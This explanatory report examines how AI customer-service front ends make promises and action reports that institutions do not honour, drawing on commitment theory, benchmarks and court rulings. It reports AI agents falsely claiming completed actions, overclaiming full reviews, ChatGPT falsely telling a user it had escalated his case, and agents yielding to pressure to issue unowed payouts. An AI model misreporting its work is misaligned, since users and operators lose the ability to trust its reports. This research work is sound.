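# Keeping an AI front end consistent with what the institution will actually do

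## How an AI's words come apart from what the institution does

Companies and public agencies now let AI systems answer the public in their name. When a customer asks about a bill, a refund or a booking, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, writes the reply. Often the same system can also look up an account, open a complaint or send money. The system the public deals with is the front end. The back office consists of the billing software, the case database, and the staff who carry out or refuse to carry out what the front end's replies call for.

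An AI can promise a customer something the institution then doesn't do. Robert Brown, a homeowner in Utah, asked Choice Home Warranty by chat for the maximum payout of $3,000 toward a new air conditioner. The chatbot agreed and later assured him several times that the "payout has been initiated", but no money came. When Brown telephoned, an employee told him that the company had been running an AI for about a week and that it was giving customers wrong messages, according to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*. Both that article and ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful* report that the company conceded the miscommunication but refused to pay. It sent the check only after a KSL reporter got in touch. What the company needed to fix depends on whether the chatbot ever sent a payment instruction, which neither account establishes.

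### The parts of a front end

*Customer support agent*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains how to build such a system. Its example is Eva, an assistant for an invented car insurer called Acme. The developer starts with a system prompt, a standing instruction that gives the model its role and that customers do not see. The developer then adds to it company information (products, opening hours, a telephone number), a few example conversations, and a list of prohibitions, including "Don't make promises or enter into agreements it's not authorized to make."

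A large company has too many documents to give the model for each question, so many front ends use retrieval. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages closest to the customer's question, and gives those to the model. If the right passage is missing from the document store or ranks too low, the model answers without it.

The model needs a tool call for anything that changes from hour to hour, such as an account balance. A tool call is a structured request that makes other software act. Eva has one tool, which calculates a quote from five fields (make, model, year, mileage and driver's age). The model fills in the fields, the operator's program calculates the quote and returns it, and the model puts the result into a sentence. If the model writes a sentence without making a tool call, Anthropic's sample program passes it straight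 to the customer without checking it against any record. The sample also uses a placeholder for the real pricing software, which returns $100 a month for every car. If a developer forgot to replace the placeholder, the assistant would accurately report a price that no underwriter had agreed to.

Some tool calls only read a record, while state-changing calls alter it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer-service desks that use both kinds. Its retail desk gives the agent six tools that read and seven that write, over a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders. That database is the system of record, which the institution treats as the truth about a case. In the benchmark's predecessor, *τ-bench* (2024), the agent can reach the database only through tools, and the simulated customer cannot see the calls or their results. Real customers usually can't see them either,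 so when the agent says it has changed a record, they have to trust that it made the call.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026), which scores assistants on 132 hand-written customer-service cases, applies the rule that "approving in words without the tool is not approval." Calling the tool doesn't guarantee the action either, because the receiving software may reject a well-formed request. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of spoken assistants, therefore separates producing a call, sending it, and checking what happened afterward.

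### An invented example

In this invented example, an energy supplier charges a $40 late fee. Under the rule on its website, it waives the fee once in 12 months if the customer asks within 30 days of the bill. An unpublished staff memo excludes customers on payment plans from the waiver.

A customer on a payment plan asks the supplier's AI to remove the fee. She is within the 30 days and has had no waiver in the past year. The AI replies, "I've waived your fee, and a billing specialist will call you by Friday."

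### Three versions of one rule

The supplier has more than one late-fee rule. The written policy is the rule as published. The encoded policy is the rule as programmed, in whatever software allows or blocks a waiver. Practice is what staff in fact do. Suppose the supplier's programmers worked from the website, so that their program checks the date of the bill and the date of the last waiver and nothing else. The customer's request then comes out like this:

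| Version of the rule | Where it sits | Result for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The supplier's website | Waive the $40 |
| Encoded policy | The billing program | Waive the $40 |
| Practice | Billing staff, working from the memo | Refuse |

The AI's reply matches the website and the program but contradicts the staff. If the programmers had worked from the memo instead, the front end would have refused her and the staff would have backed the refusal, but the supplier would have broken its published rule. Whether the AI followed the policy depends on which version of the policy is meant.

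Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, put part of this into notation. They treat a policy as a function that takes a state σ (the customer's records and the conversation so far) and an action a (a tool call with its details) and returns *permit* or *deny*. The specified policy, π_spec, is the one the agent receives in writing. The required policy, π_req, is the one the organization really needs it to follow. The policy gap is the set of all cases where the two disagree:

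Gap = { (σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a) }

If the memo reflects what the supplier wants, the payment-plan customer's waiver belongs to this set. Choi and colleagues distinguish execution failures, in which the agent breaks the written rule, from alignment failures, in which it follows a written rule that is wrong. One of their examples is an airline policy that offers compensation when a flight is late *and* the customer wants to change or cancel. The airline meant a delay alone to qualify, so an agent that follows the text turns away people the airline intended to pay.

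The two-way comparison leaves out cases where staff follow neither the written policy nor the required one, such as when they are still following a memo that management forgot to withdraw.

Such gaps are common because of how people write procedures. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) draws on older workplace studies, including John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's work distinguishing the official description of a job from the way people do it. A procedure typically records what to do in the intended case but rarely records the times when the same step went badly, so that knowledge stays with staff as anecdotes.

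*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem. AI developers had to build a customer-service agent from a company's records, but in some tasks they could learn 20 to 25 of the requirements only by asking a simulated client. Agents scored an average of 0.16 out of 1 when the developer asked the client nothing, and 0.50 when it asked four or more questions. This is a correlation, and developers that ask questions may also be better in other ways. Still, some failures were clearly avoidable. One developer searched three times for a memo cited in the company's records, declared the gap "inherent to the task", and delivered the agent anyway. It could have gotten the missing figure, $2,500, by asking the client one question.

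### Where the supplier's reply can fail

There are five places to look when the customer's fee reappears or her phone stays silent.

An AI can misstate what the institution will do because its source text is wrong or outdated. Suppose the supplier once allowed 60 days, cut the period to 30, and left the old page in the document store. The model may then retrieve the old page and apply it correctly. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated airline with more than 10,000 documents, whose rules changed in stages. Agents that searched the raw documents, which keep the superseded rule alongside its replacement, did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on tickets under a changed rule than on tickets under a brand-new one. The gap was only 3 to 7 points for agents working from condensed notes that their builders rewrote at each stage.

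**Invented policy.** The supplier's published rule sets no deadline for callbacks, so the model may have invented "by Friday". In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched devices. The company's support bot, "Sam", told them by email that this was due to a new login policy. There was no such policy, and a cofounder apologized (Goldman 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Agents seem more likely to make this kind of error when the documents leave something out. When Devanathan and colleagues deleted the clause that named the team responsible for a certain kind of request, agents from six of the seven builders failed every ticket that depended on it. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note, and assured customers that it was the right team or that the request was on its way there.

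An AI agent may tell a customer "I've waived your fee" when the fee has not been waived, perhaps because the model never made the tool call or the billing software rejected it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined the failures among 9,876 simulated conversations. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent's last message announced a completed action that had not happened, compared with 3% in telecom. The telecom figure may be lower because the simulated customer could check the state of their own phone, though one such setting cannot prove this. Agents can also make the opposite mistake. Shi and colleagues describe one that told a customer a booking had failed when the request had timed out but the booking had gone through.

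When an AI front end promises a customer that a specialist will call by Friday, the customer's name has to reach a specialist's queue. That takes a handoff, the transfer of a case from the AI to a member of staff. If the front end has no tool for making handoffs, the promise is an empty commitment, because nothing in the system could carry it out. If it has the tool but didn't use it, the customer still won't get the call.

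Even when the software has no bug, staff may follow a different rule from the one the AI applied. Suppose the waiver went through, the account shows no fee, and the billing team received the request for a call. On Thursday a specialist opens the account, sees the payment plan, applies the memo and puts the $40 fee back.

All five cases look identical on the customer's screen and in the chat transcript, because the sentence is the same in each. To tell them apart, the supplier has to compare the transcript with its documents, tool calls and staff queue, and with the later history of the account.

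### How this differs from factual error

A false statement by a language model is usually called a hallucination. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations, which researchers judge against the model's input or against knowledge of the world, from overclaims, which are an agent's false reports of its own work and are checked against its tool records. The supplier's reply also has to be checked against what the supplier does next. The statement "a billing specialist will call you by Friday" becomes true if someone calls, whereas nothing a chatbot's owner does can correct a wrong boiling point for water. Choice Home Warranty did not intend to pay the $3,000 its chatbot promised, but then paid it.

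So an institution can fix a mismatch either by correcting the AI's statement or by honoring it. A statement can also be accurate when the AI makes it but no longer hold a week later, as with the waiver that the specialist reversed.

A disclaimer ("This assistant can make mistakes. Please check important information.") helps when the customer can check what the AI said. She can see on the website that the period is 30 days, not 60, but she cannot see whether the AI made a tool call or whether her name is in a queue, and she cannot read an unpublished memo. Few customers would probably try to check anyway. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, asks why anyone would fact-check a chatbot that carries the company's own branding and an official role. It cites Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong account of bereavement fares.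 In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even when another firm supplied it.

Better models make fewer false promises. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models with no tools to do things later, such as send reminders or call back. Four small open models made a false promise or a false report in 45.9% of replies, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Better models should also invent fewer policies. But strong models still give in when customers press them to break rules. In Devanathan and colleagues' simulated airline, ineligible customers politely asked the agent to skip a rule or make an exception, and roughly nine in ten agents issued payouts that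 the airline did not owe, even when they had the rule on file.

Improving a model's accuracy cannot supply facts it never receives. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model cannot reliably infer from general training which remedy a particular company offers first. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats such cases as a separate class, in which the right decision depends on facts about the organization that the model cannot see. Choi and colleagues similarly found that methods that let an agent learn from experience, but took the written policy as correct, scored close to zero on tasks where that policy was wrong. Their own method added corrections from a developer who knew the real requirement, and it closed up to 82% of the gap to a human expert's result.

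An error-free model in the supplier's front end would find the published rule, check both conditions, post the waiver, confirm it, and put the customer in the queue before promising her a call. The specialist would still restore the fee on Thursday. If the model were given the memo, the front end would act consistently with the staff but refuse a waiver that the website offers. To resolve the contradiction, the supplier has to publish the exclusion or withdraw it.

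## Information, promises and reports of action

The supplier's reply to its customer contained two statements that need different checks. "I've waived your fee" reports a past action, and the account record shows whether it happened. "A billing specialist will call you by Friday" is a promise. Nobody can know before Friday whether the call will come, but an engineer can check immediately whether the front end had any way to arrange it.

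### Five kinds of statement

Most of what a front end tells the public about the institution's conduct falls into five categories. The examples use the invented supplier.

| Kind of statement | Example | True or kept if |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a rule | "We waive a late fee once in 12 months." | The supplier's rule is as stated |
| Prediction of an outcome | "Refunds usually arrive within five days." | The record of past refunds supports the estimate |
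| Promise | "We'll credit your account by Friday." | The supplier credits the account by Friday |
| Report of a completed action | "I've waived your fee." | A tool call removed the fee from the system of record |
| Referral to staff | "A billing specialist will call you by Friday." | The case reaches a specialist, who calls by Friday |

Accurate information about a rule can still mislead. When the front end quotes the supplier's website to the payment-plan customer, for example, she presumably wants to know what will happen to her own fee, which depends on the staff memo.

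A prediction can fail in one case without having been a mistake. If a customer is told that refunds usually arrive within five days and theirs takes nine, the prediction may still be accurate. Only the supplier's records of many refunds could show otherwise, so a single transcript is poor evidence for or against a prediction.

Computer scientists worked on these distinctions long before chatbots, for software agents that trade and negotiate. Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008) distinguishes a dialectical commitment, a position on what is true, from a practical commitment, an obligation to bring something about. The same words can create either. A stock quote, for example, may be a claim about the current price or an undertaking to sell at that price.

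Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, gave informing and promising the same formal definition because both make the speaker answerable to the hearer for a proposition. They set aside the philosophical distinction called direction of fit, in which a statement of fact should match the world, while a promise obliges someone to make the world match it. They expected this difference to matter when a commitment fails, and for a front end it does. If the AI gives the wrong deadline for a waiver, the supplier can usually repair the error by giving the customer the right one before she relies on it. If the AI has promised a call, telling her in advance that nobody will call still breaks the promise.

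### The parts of a commitment

Tang and colleagues, whose study of empty commitments comes up below, write a commitment as six parts:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless the release ρ frees the debtor. The supplier's callback promise fills the places like this:

| Part | Symbol | The callback promise |
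|---|---|---|
| Debtor | x | The energy supplier |
| Creditor | y | The customer |
| Condition | φ | None, so the supplier owes the call from the start |
| Action | α | A billing specialist telephones her |
| Time window | δ | By Friday |
| Release | ρ | She tells the supplier she no longer needs the call |

Writing a promise out this way shows what it lacks. "We'll look into it" has no time window and hardly any action, so the customer can never show that the supplier was late or broke the promise.

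The six-part form combines older ones. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, used four places, C(x, y, G, p), where p is the state of affairs that discharges the commitment and G is the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes between debtor and creditor. Singh left time out for simplicity and treated release as an operation on a commitment, like creating, discharging, canceling, delegating and assigning it. A group can itself be an agent in this scheme, so the supplier can be the debtor even though the AI wrote the sentence. Outside observers can judge whether the debtor has met the commitment without knowing anything about the debtor's mind, so they don't need to know whether the language model "meant" its promise.

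Fornara and Colombetti added time to commitments. In their version, the content of a commitment has an interval, and it must either become true at some moment in that interval or stay true throughout. The callback only has to happen once before Friday. A waiver is different, because a customer who hears that her fee is gone will assume it will stay gone. If the supplier owes her that, the specialist who restores the $40 on Thursday breaks a commitment, even though "I've waived your fee" was a true report when the AI made it.

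The two schemes differ on who may cancel a commitment. Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor cancel, so the supplier would need the customer's consent to withdraw the waiver. Singh also lets the debtor cancel, subject to the group's policies, arguing that agents sometimes cannot or will not do what they committed to and that a system that never allowed this would be too rigid. An institution has to decide which rule its front end follows, because "we'll waive it" is a much weaker promise if the billing team can reverse it at will.

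### Why one agent cannot commit another

A referral to staff looks like an ordinary promise, except that the person who must act did not make it. Fornara and Colombetti hold that "one cannot directly commit somebody else" unless the speaker has authority over them. Their definitions make the contrast plain:

- promise(a, b, P): a becomes the debtor, and owes b that P will come about.
- request(a, b, P): b becomes a possible debtor, and owes a nothing until b accepts.

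They call the result of a request a precommitment. The hearer can accept it, reject it, or do what the speaker asked, and it lapses if the hearer does not respond within a set time. Singh's delegate operation follows the same principle. The new debtor or the group can transfer a commitment, but the old debtor cannot do so alone.

In the supplier's case the specialist never saw the sentence "a billing specialist will call you by Friday", and writing it to the customer put no duty on anyone in billing. To reach billing, the AI has to file a ticket, which is a request. The supplier, as employer, does have authority over its specialists and can instruct them to treat every ticket as work they have accepted. The ticketing tool then lends the AI a small part of that authority. (Whether billing has enough people to make the calls is a matter of staffing.)

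The supplier may owe the customer a call as soon as the AI promises one, but the specialist's duty to the supplier to make that call begins only when a ticket arrives. If the AI promises a call without filing a ticket, the supplier may owe the customer a call that none of its employees knows about.

### Three hard cases

"You should be eligible for the waiver" mentions no action or time. Singh would call it a dialectical commitment, a position on how the rule applies to this customer, with "should" as a hedge. Tang and colleagues count only promises, offers and pledges to do something later, so a checker built to their definition would presumably let the sentence through. But the customer may well hear what the buyer hears in a stock quote, a promise that the supplier will waive the fee if she asks. A supplier that doesn't mean this needs to add who decides: "The published rule covers you,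 but billing makes the decision." If it does mean to waive the fee on request, the honest wording is a conditional promise, with her request as the condition φ.

"I'll pass this on" promises only that the AI will pass the message on, so the AI keeps its word by filing a ticket even if nobody ever answers it. If the front end has no ticketing tool, the AI can't keep that promise. The instructions that Tang and colleagues gave their judge model treat "will pass it on" as a promise and "I've passed your request on" as a claim of completed action. Customers probably don't notice the difference, but an operator has to, because the claim is already false if there is no ticket, while the AI can still keep the promise by filing one before its turn ends.

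An offer such as "Want me to draft it?" fits Fornara and Colombetti's conditional promise well: if you say yes, I will draft it. Tang and colleagues record offers but leave them out of their headline figures, because the user's "yes" makes the program run again and it can do the drafting then. They treat promises that depend only on the user's next message as never empty. That works for drafting text, which any language model can do, but works badly when a front end with no tool for removing fees asks, "Want me to remove the fee?" A customer who says yes then either learns that the front end can't remove the fee or is falsely told that the fee is gone. For customer service, it is sensible to check offers against the list of tools as well.

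### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that writes "I will remind you tomorrow" normally stops running when it finishes the sentence, and runs again only when the user writes. Tang and colleagues turned this observation into a test that can be applied without waiting to see whether the promise is kept. A promise is feasible if some sequence of actions available to the agent would fulfil it within its time window when its condition holds. The available actions depend on the agent's tools and on whether it can act after its turn, schedule later actions, remember earlier conversations, and create obligations for other people. If no such sequence exists, the promise is an empty commitment from the moment the agent makes it.

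A commitment can be empty in three ways, and more than one can apply to the same promise. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it writes "I'll email you the summary" without an email tool. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the agent is not running and nothing can wake it. In an agentive failure, somebody else must act and the agent cannot make them do so, as with "A colleague will call you back."

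If the right tool exists, the agent still has to use it. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored when the agent calls an enabling tool in the same turn, and unanchored when it does not. Their rule requires only that the call be made, so a promise that billing will call by Friday would count as anchored even if the agent's ticket asked billing to call next month.

The benchmark contains 293 single-message requests for something to happen later: 93 for reminders, and 50 each for monitoring, callbacks, later delivery, and remembering a fact for next time. The researchers took 114 from commands to voice assistants and 26 from customer-support data, and wrote the other 153 from templates. They also searched two large collections of chatbot conversations but found no usable requests, because people there asked only for text.

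Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) answered every request in five setups. In each setup the model played either a general assistant or a support agent for a fictional utility company. A reply failed if it contained an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false action claim. The following rates are for prompts with no information about what the models could do between messages.

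| Setup | General assistant | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 30.6% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% | 18.3% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% | 16.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets to staff | 23.7% | 16.7% |

The 45.9% consists of 37.2% empty commitments and 8.7% false action claims, such as "Done! I've set a reminder." The combined rate ranges from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. Most of the remaining replies were deferrals, in which the model said it couldn't do the task or told the user how to get it done.

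The support agent's figures are more relevant to a company's help desk, and they are lower. Averaged over both roles, models without tools failed on 12.0% of the requests from customer-support data and 51.7% of the templated ones. They failed most often on requests to remember something, at 82.0%. The headline rate comes from small models given a demanding set of requests, so an actual help desk should expect a different rate.

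With no tools, 27.3% of the support agent's promises were agentive failures, meaning promises that a colleague or a team would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. A model that speaks for an organization makes promises on behalf of its staff. Agentive failures disappeared when the researchers gave the support agent the ticketing tool. The scheduler and the memory likewise removed most of the failures they addressed and left the others. An institution therefore has to supply a tool for each kind of thing its front end is likely to promise, or keep the front end from promising it.

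Supplying a tool does not guarantee that the model calls it. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a detail, such as the time of the reminder, general assistants failed to back 7.6% of feasible promises with a call when they had the scheduler, 8.6% with the memory tool and 2.3% with the ticket tool. A model's caution without tools did not predict good judgment with them. Gemma and Qwen deferred most when they had no tools, but with the scheduler they declined 9.3% and 15.0% of the requests they could have served. Llama failed in half of its replies without tools, but with the scheduler it backed 77.1% of replies with a call and declined almost nothing it could do.

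OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers ran separately, failed in 4.4% of replies as a general assistant with no tools. It made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies. When given a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and only 1.2% of its promises were unanchored. Stronger models now rarely make this mistake in short exchanges, so institutions that run small, cheap models are most exposed to it.

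### Three fixes and their cost in refusals

An operator can eliminate empty commitments by having the agent refuse every request. For each fix, Tang and colleagues therefore also report over-refusal, the share of requests that the agent could have served but declined.

The simplest fix the researchers tested was to add a short paragraph of facts to the prompt, such as that the model runs only when the user sends a message. The second fix, the capability card, also adds instructions. The model must call the scheduling tool immediately if the user wants something done later, never promise what it has not scheduled, and say so plainly if no tool can do the task. The third, detect and rewrite, runs a checker on each finished reply. If the checker flags an unsupported promise or claim, the same model rewrites the reply to remove it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, for the four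 open models as general assistants.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Detect and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling a model the facts nearly halves its failures when it has no tools, but doesn't reduce them when it has a scheduler. A model that learns it cannot act between messages makes fewer promises, but it does not call its scheduler more often. The capability card does much more when the model has no tools, but models with both the card and a scheduler began to decline requests for reminders they could have set.

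Detect and rewrite has the best results in the table, although it too raised over-refusal by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory. Its main weakness is that the rewriting step never adds the missing tool call. If the supplier's AI has promised a call without filing a ticket, the customer reads after the rewrite that the AI has not arranged a call and that she can telephone billing herself. That is honest, and far better than having her wait until Friday for a call that won't come, but she still has no ticket even though the supplier had a tool for filing one. None of the three fixes reliably got models to use the tools they had. A better design for the supplier would probably send the draft back with an instruction to file the ticket, and use the honest refusal only if that fails.

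### How far to trust the figures

The checker is itself partly a language model. A detector first picks out the promises in a reply without being shown which tools the agent had. Fixed rules then determine whether each promise was feasible and anchored, and a judge model answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it claims an action that no tool performed.

Two people labeled 300 of the replies by hand and agreed closely with each other. The checker caught 92% of the failures they found (recall 0.92), but about three in ten of the replies it flagged were not failures by their labels (precision 0.69). These were typically replies that the checker labeled empty commitments and the people labeled deferrals or clarifying questions.

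This affects the 45.9% figure. If we count every such disagreement as a false alarm, and add nothing for the failures the checker missed, the rate is still at least 31.5% for the four open models together and 24.3% for the best of them. The conclusion that small models often promise the impossible still holds, but the exact figure is unreliable. The comparisons between fixes are more reliable because the same checker scored both sides.

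Precision is the bigger worry for an operator who wants to run the checker on live conversations, because the labeled sample contained far more suspicious replies than ordinary traffic does. When the researchers ran the checker on 49,368 replies from older chatbots without tools, people confirmed only 7 of 49 flagged empty commitments. Most of the false alarms were promises inside a story or email the user had asked for, or remarks about what the model would do next in the same reply. The checker should do better on a billing assistant, which writes few stories, but the supplier ought to measure it on its own transcripts before letting it rewrite replies.

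The benchmark has other limits. Every request is a single message in English, so no customer pushes back or changes the subject. The tools are mock-ups with fixed results, so the test shows little about what a model tells a customer when real software rejects or delays a request. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge model, so it graded its own replies, and it ran under different settings from the open models. Its 4.4% is encouraging but does not support a careful comparison with their results.

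### Reports of work that did not happen

A false report of action can do more damage than an empty promise, because a customer who believes the matter is closed has no due date to prompt them to check. False reports also seem to persist in stronger models when the task is longer than setting a single reminder.

Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer service conversations from τ²-bench by their wording. Of these, 616 (35.6%) claimed a success that had not occurred, such as a refund the agent said it had "processed". Another 753 admitted failure, asked for confirmation or announced a handoff, and the remaining 361 fit neither group clearly. Because only the wording counted, a message such as "transferring you to a human agent" would usually be classed as honest whether or not a transfer took place, so the 35.6% may leave out some false referrals.

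Smyth and colleagues studied longer work in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review sets of files for five tasks, such as a security audit or a sprint plan, and to report how they had scoped the review. They then checked the tool records to see which files the agents had opened. The standard was lenient, since seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it.

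Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, with rates for individual models ranging from 59% to 96%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

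These results contrast with GPT-6.1 Sol's clean record on false action claims, but both the models and the tasks were different. Setting a reminder takes one call, so doing it is hardly more trouble than claiming to have done it. Reading dozens of files is far more work than writing a sentence that says they were read. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion when graders cannot see whether the work took place, though they did not test this. They also point out that OpenAI had already trained against false claims by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 models released after that work still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

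Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to be demanding and warn against applying the rates to all agent work, so their results are not a reason to expect four in five of a help desk's reports to mislead. The nearest equivalent for the supplier would be a report such as "I've gone through all your bills from the past two years and found no error." The program's log shows which bills it opened, so the supplier can check the report against the log without asking the model.

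A matching tool call is not always enough either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that overstated success was the largest class of unfaithful claims, with 235 claims, or 69.3%. In one case the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place. An AI that refunded the right amount to a closed bank card would make the same sort of report. The log would show a successful refund, but the customer would still be without her money.

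### False claims of escalation

Users will find it especially hard to check an AI system's claim that it has alerted a human, and they may rely on that claim when they most need help. The best-known case concerns Allan Brooks, a Canadian who exchanged over a million words with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in about a month. ChatGPT had persuaded him that he had made mathematical discoveries. When he realized they were worthless, he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI and pressed it for proof. According to Futurism, it answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review".

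Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. Fortune (2025) reports that he found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI.

The three failures that Tang and colleagues define cover what ChatGPT told Brooks. "I will escalate this" is a promise that depends on someone at OpenAI receiving the report. If ChatGPT had no channel for that, the promise was empty, and if it had one but did not use it, the promise was unanchored. "I have flagged this" is a false action claim either way. Brooks sensibly asked for evidence, but got only more text from the model he doubted. A confirmation sent by the complaints system itself, with a case number that staff could look up, would have given him something to check.

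One case cannot show how often this happens, and a month-long conversation with a distressed user is very different from a billing query. But the error is clearly harmful, because someone who believes that a person at the company is already reviewing the problem has less reason to call, write, or ask anyone else for help. Brooks has since sued OpenAI in California, and his *Amended Complaint* (2025) also names its chief executive, Samuel Altman, as a defendant.

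## Whether the AI's words count as the institution's own

When an AI gives a customer false information, either the customer or the institution ends up paying for the mistake. The case for making the institution pay has three premises:

1. The institution chose to have the system answer the public.
2. The user could reasonably take the system's words as the institution's.
3. The user relied on those words and lost something as a result.

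The conclusion that the institution should bear the loss also depends on the assumption that, in fairness, a loss should fall on whoever was better able to prevent it. The energy supplier can test its AI, correct its documents and restrict its tools, while the customer sees only the reply.

Compensating a customer for a loss is different from keeping a promise to her. Suppose the supplier's customer leaves the $40 late fee unpaid because the AI told her it was gone, and the supplier then charges her a second $40. Compensation for her reliance would cover the second fee, which she would have avoided if she had known the truth. To get rid of the first fee as well, she would have to hold the supplier to the AI's words or to the rule on its website.

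### A refund the airline did not offer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers could claim the reduction after traveling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions, applied within a week, and spent months asking for the money. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

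In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone relies on. Moffatt proved all five elements of the claim.

| Element | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The speaker owed the listener a duty of care | Air Canada was providing a service to a consumer |
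| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline did not allow claims after travel |
| The speaker made it negligently | Air Canada took no reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate |
| The listener reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

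Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that a remarkable submission. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

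Moffatt received $650.88 in damages for relying on a false statement, or $812.02 in total with interest and tribunal fees. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made an offer that Air Canada had to honor. The distinction is easy to miss because he measured the loss as the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which is roughly what the promised refund would have been.

The Air Canada case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal decided it, and such a tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on its published terms but never filed the relevant part, so nobody knows whether it would have won with better evidence of those terms.

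### Choosing a system and controlling its answers

Institutions can hardly deny that they chose their front ends. They argue instead that nobody chose the particular answer.

A German cosmetic clinic, Aesthetify, tried this argument after its website chatbot told a questioner in April 2025 that its two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had the qualification. When asked again, the chatbot gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic and has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of May 12, 2026. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no such claim.

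The judges held that a business acts through the technical means it uses, even when nobody can trace how a particular answer came about. After the complaint, the clinic had its contractor add an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist status and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist", and the chatbot could no longer make the claims. To the judges, this showed that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot.

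Blocking a known error does not show that the clinic could have predicted it. But the assumption about fairness requires only that the clinic was better placed than its patients to prevent the error, which is hard to dispute. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay the association €260 in costs. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026. Still, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the ruling and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static content.

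A court in Munich, LG München I (2026), reached a similar view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When people searched for a local publishing house, Google's autocomplete offered the German word for "scam". If they accepted it, the overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher lured customers into subscription traps. It also linked the publisher to dubious companies, though none of the pages it cited made that connection. On May 28, 2026, the court issued an interim injunction against most of the disputed statements. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

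This meant Google lost a legal protection for search engines. In Germany, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages normally has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges reasoned that an overview contains new statements, which Google can compare with the overview's sources. Google is set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

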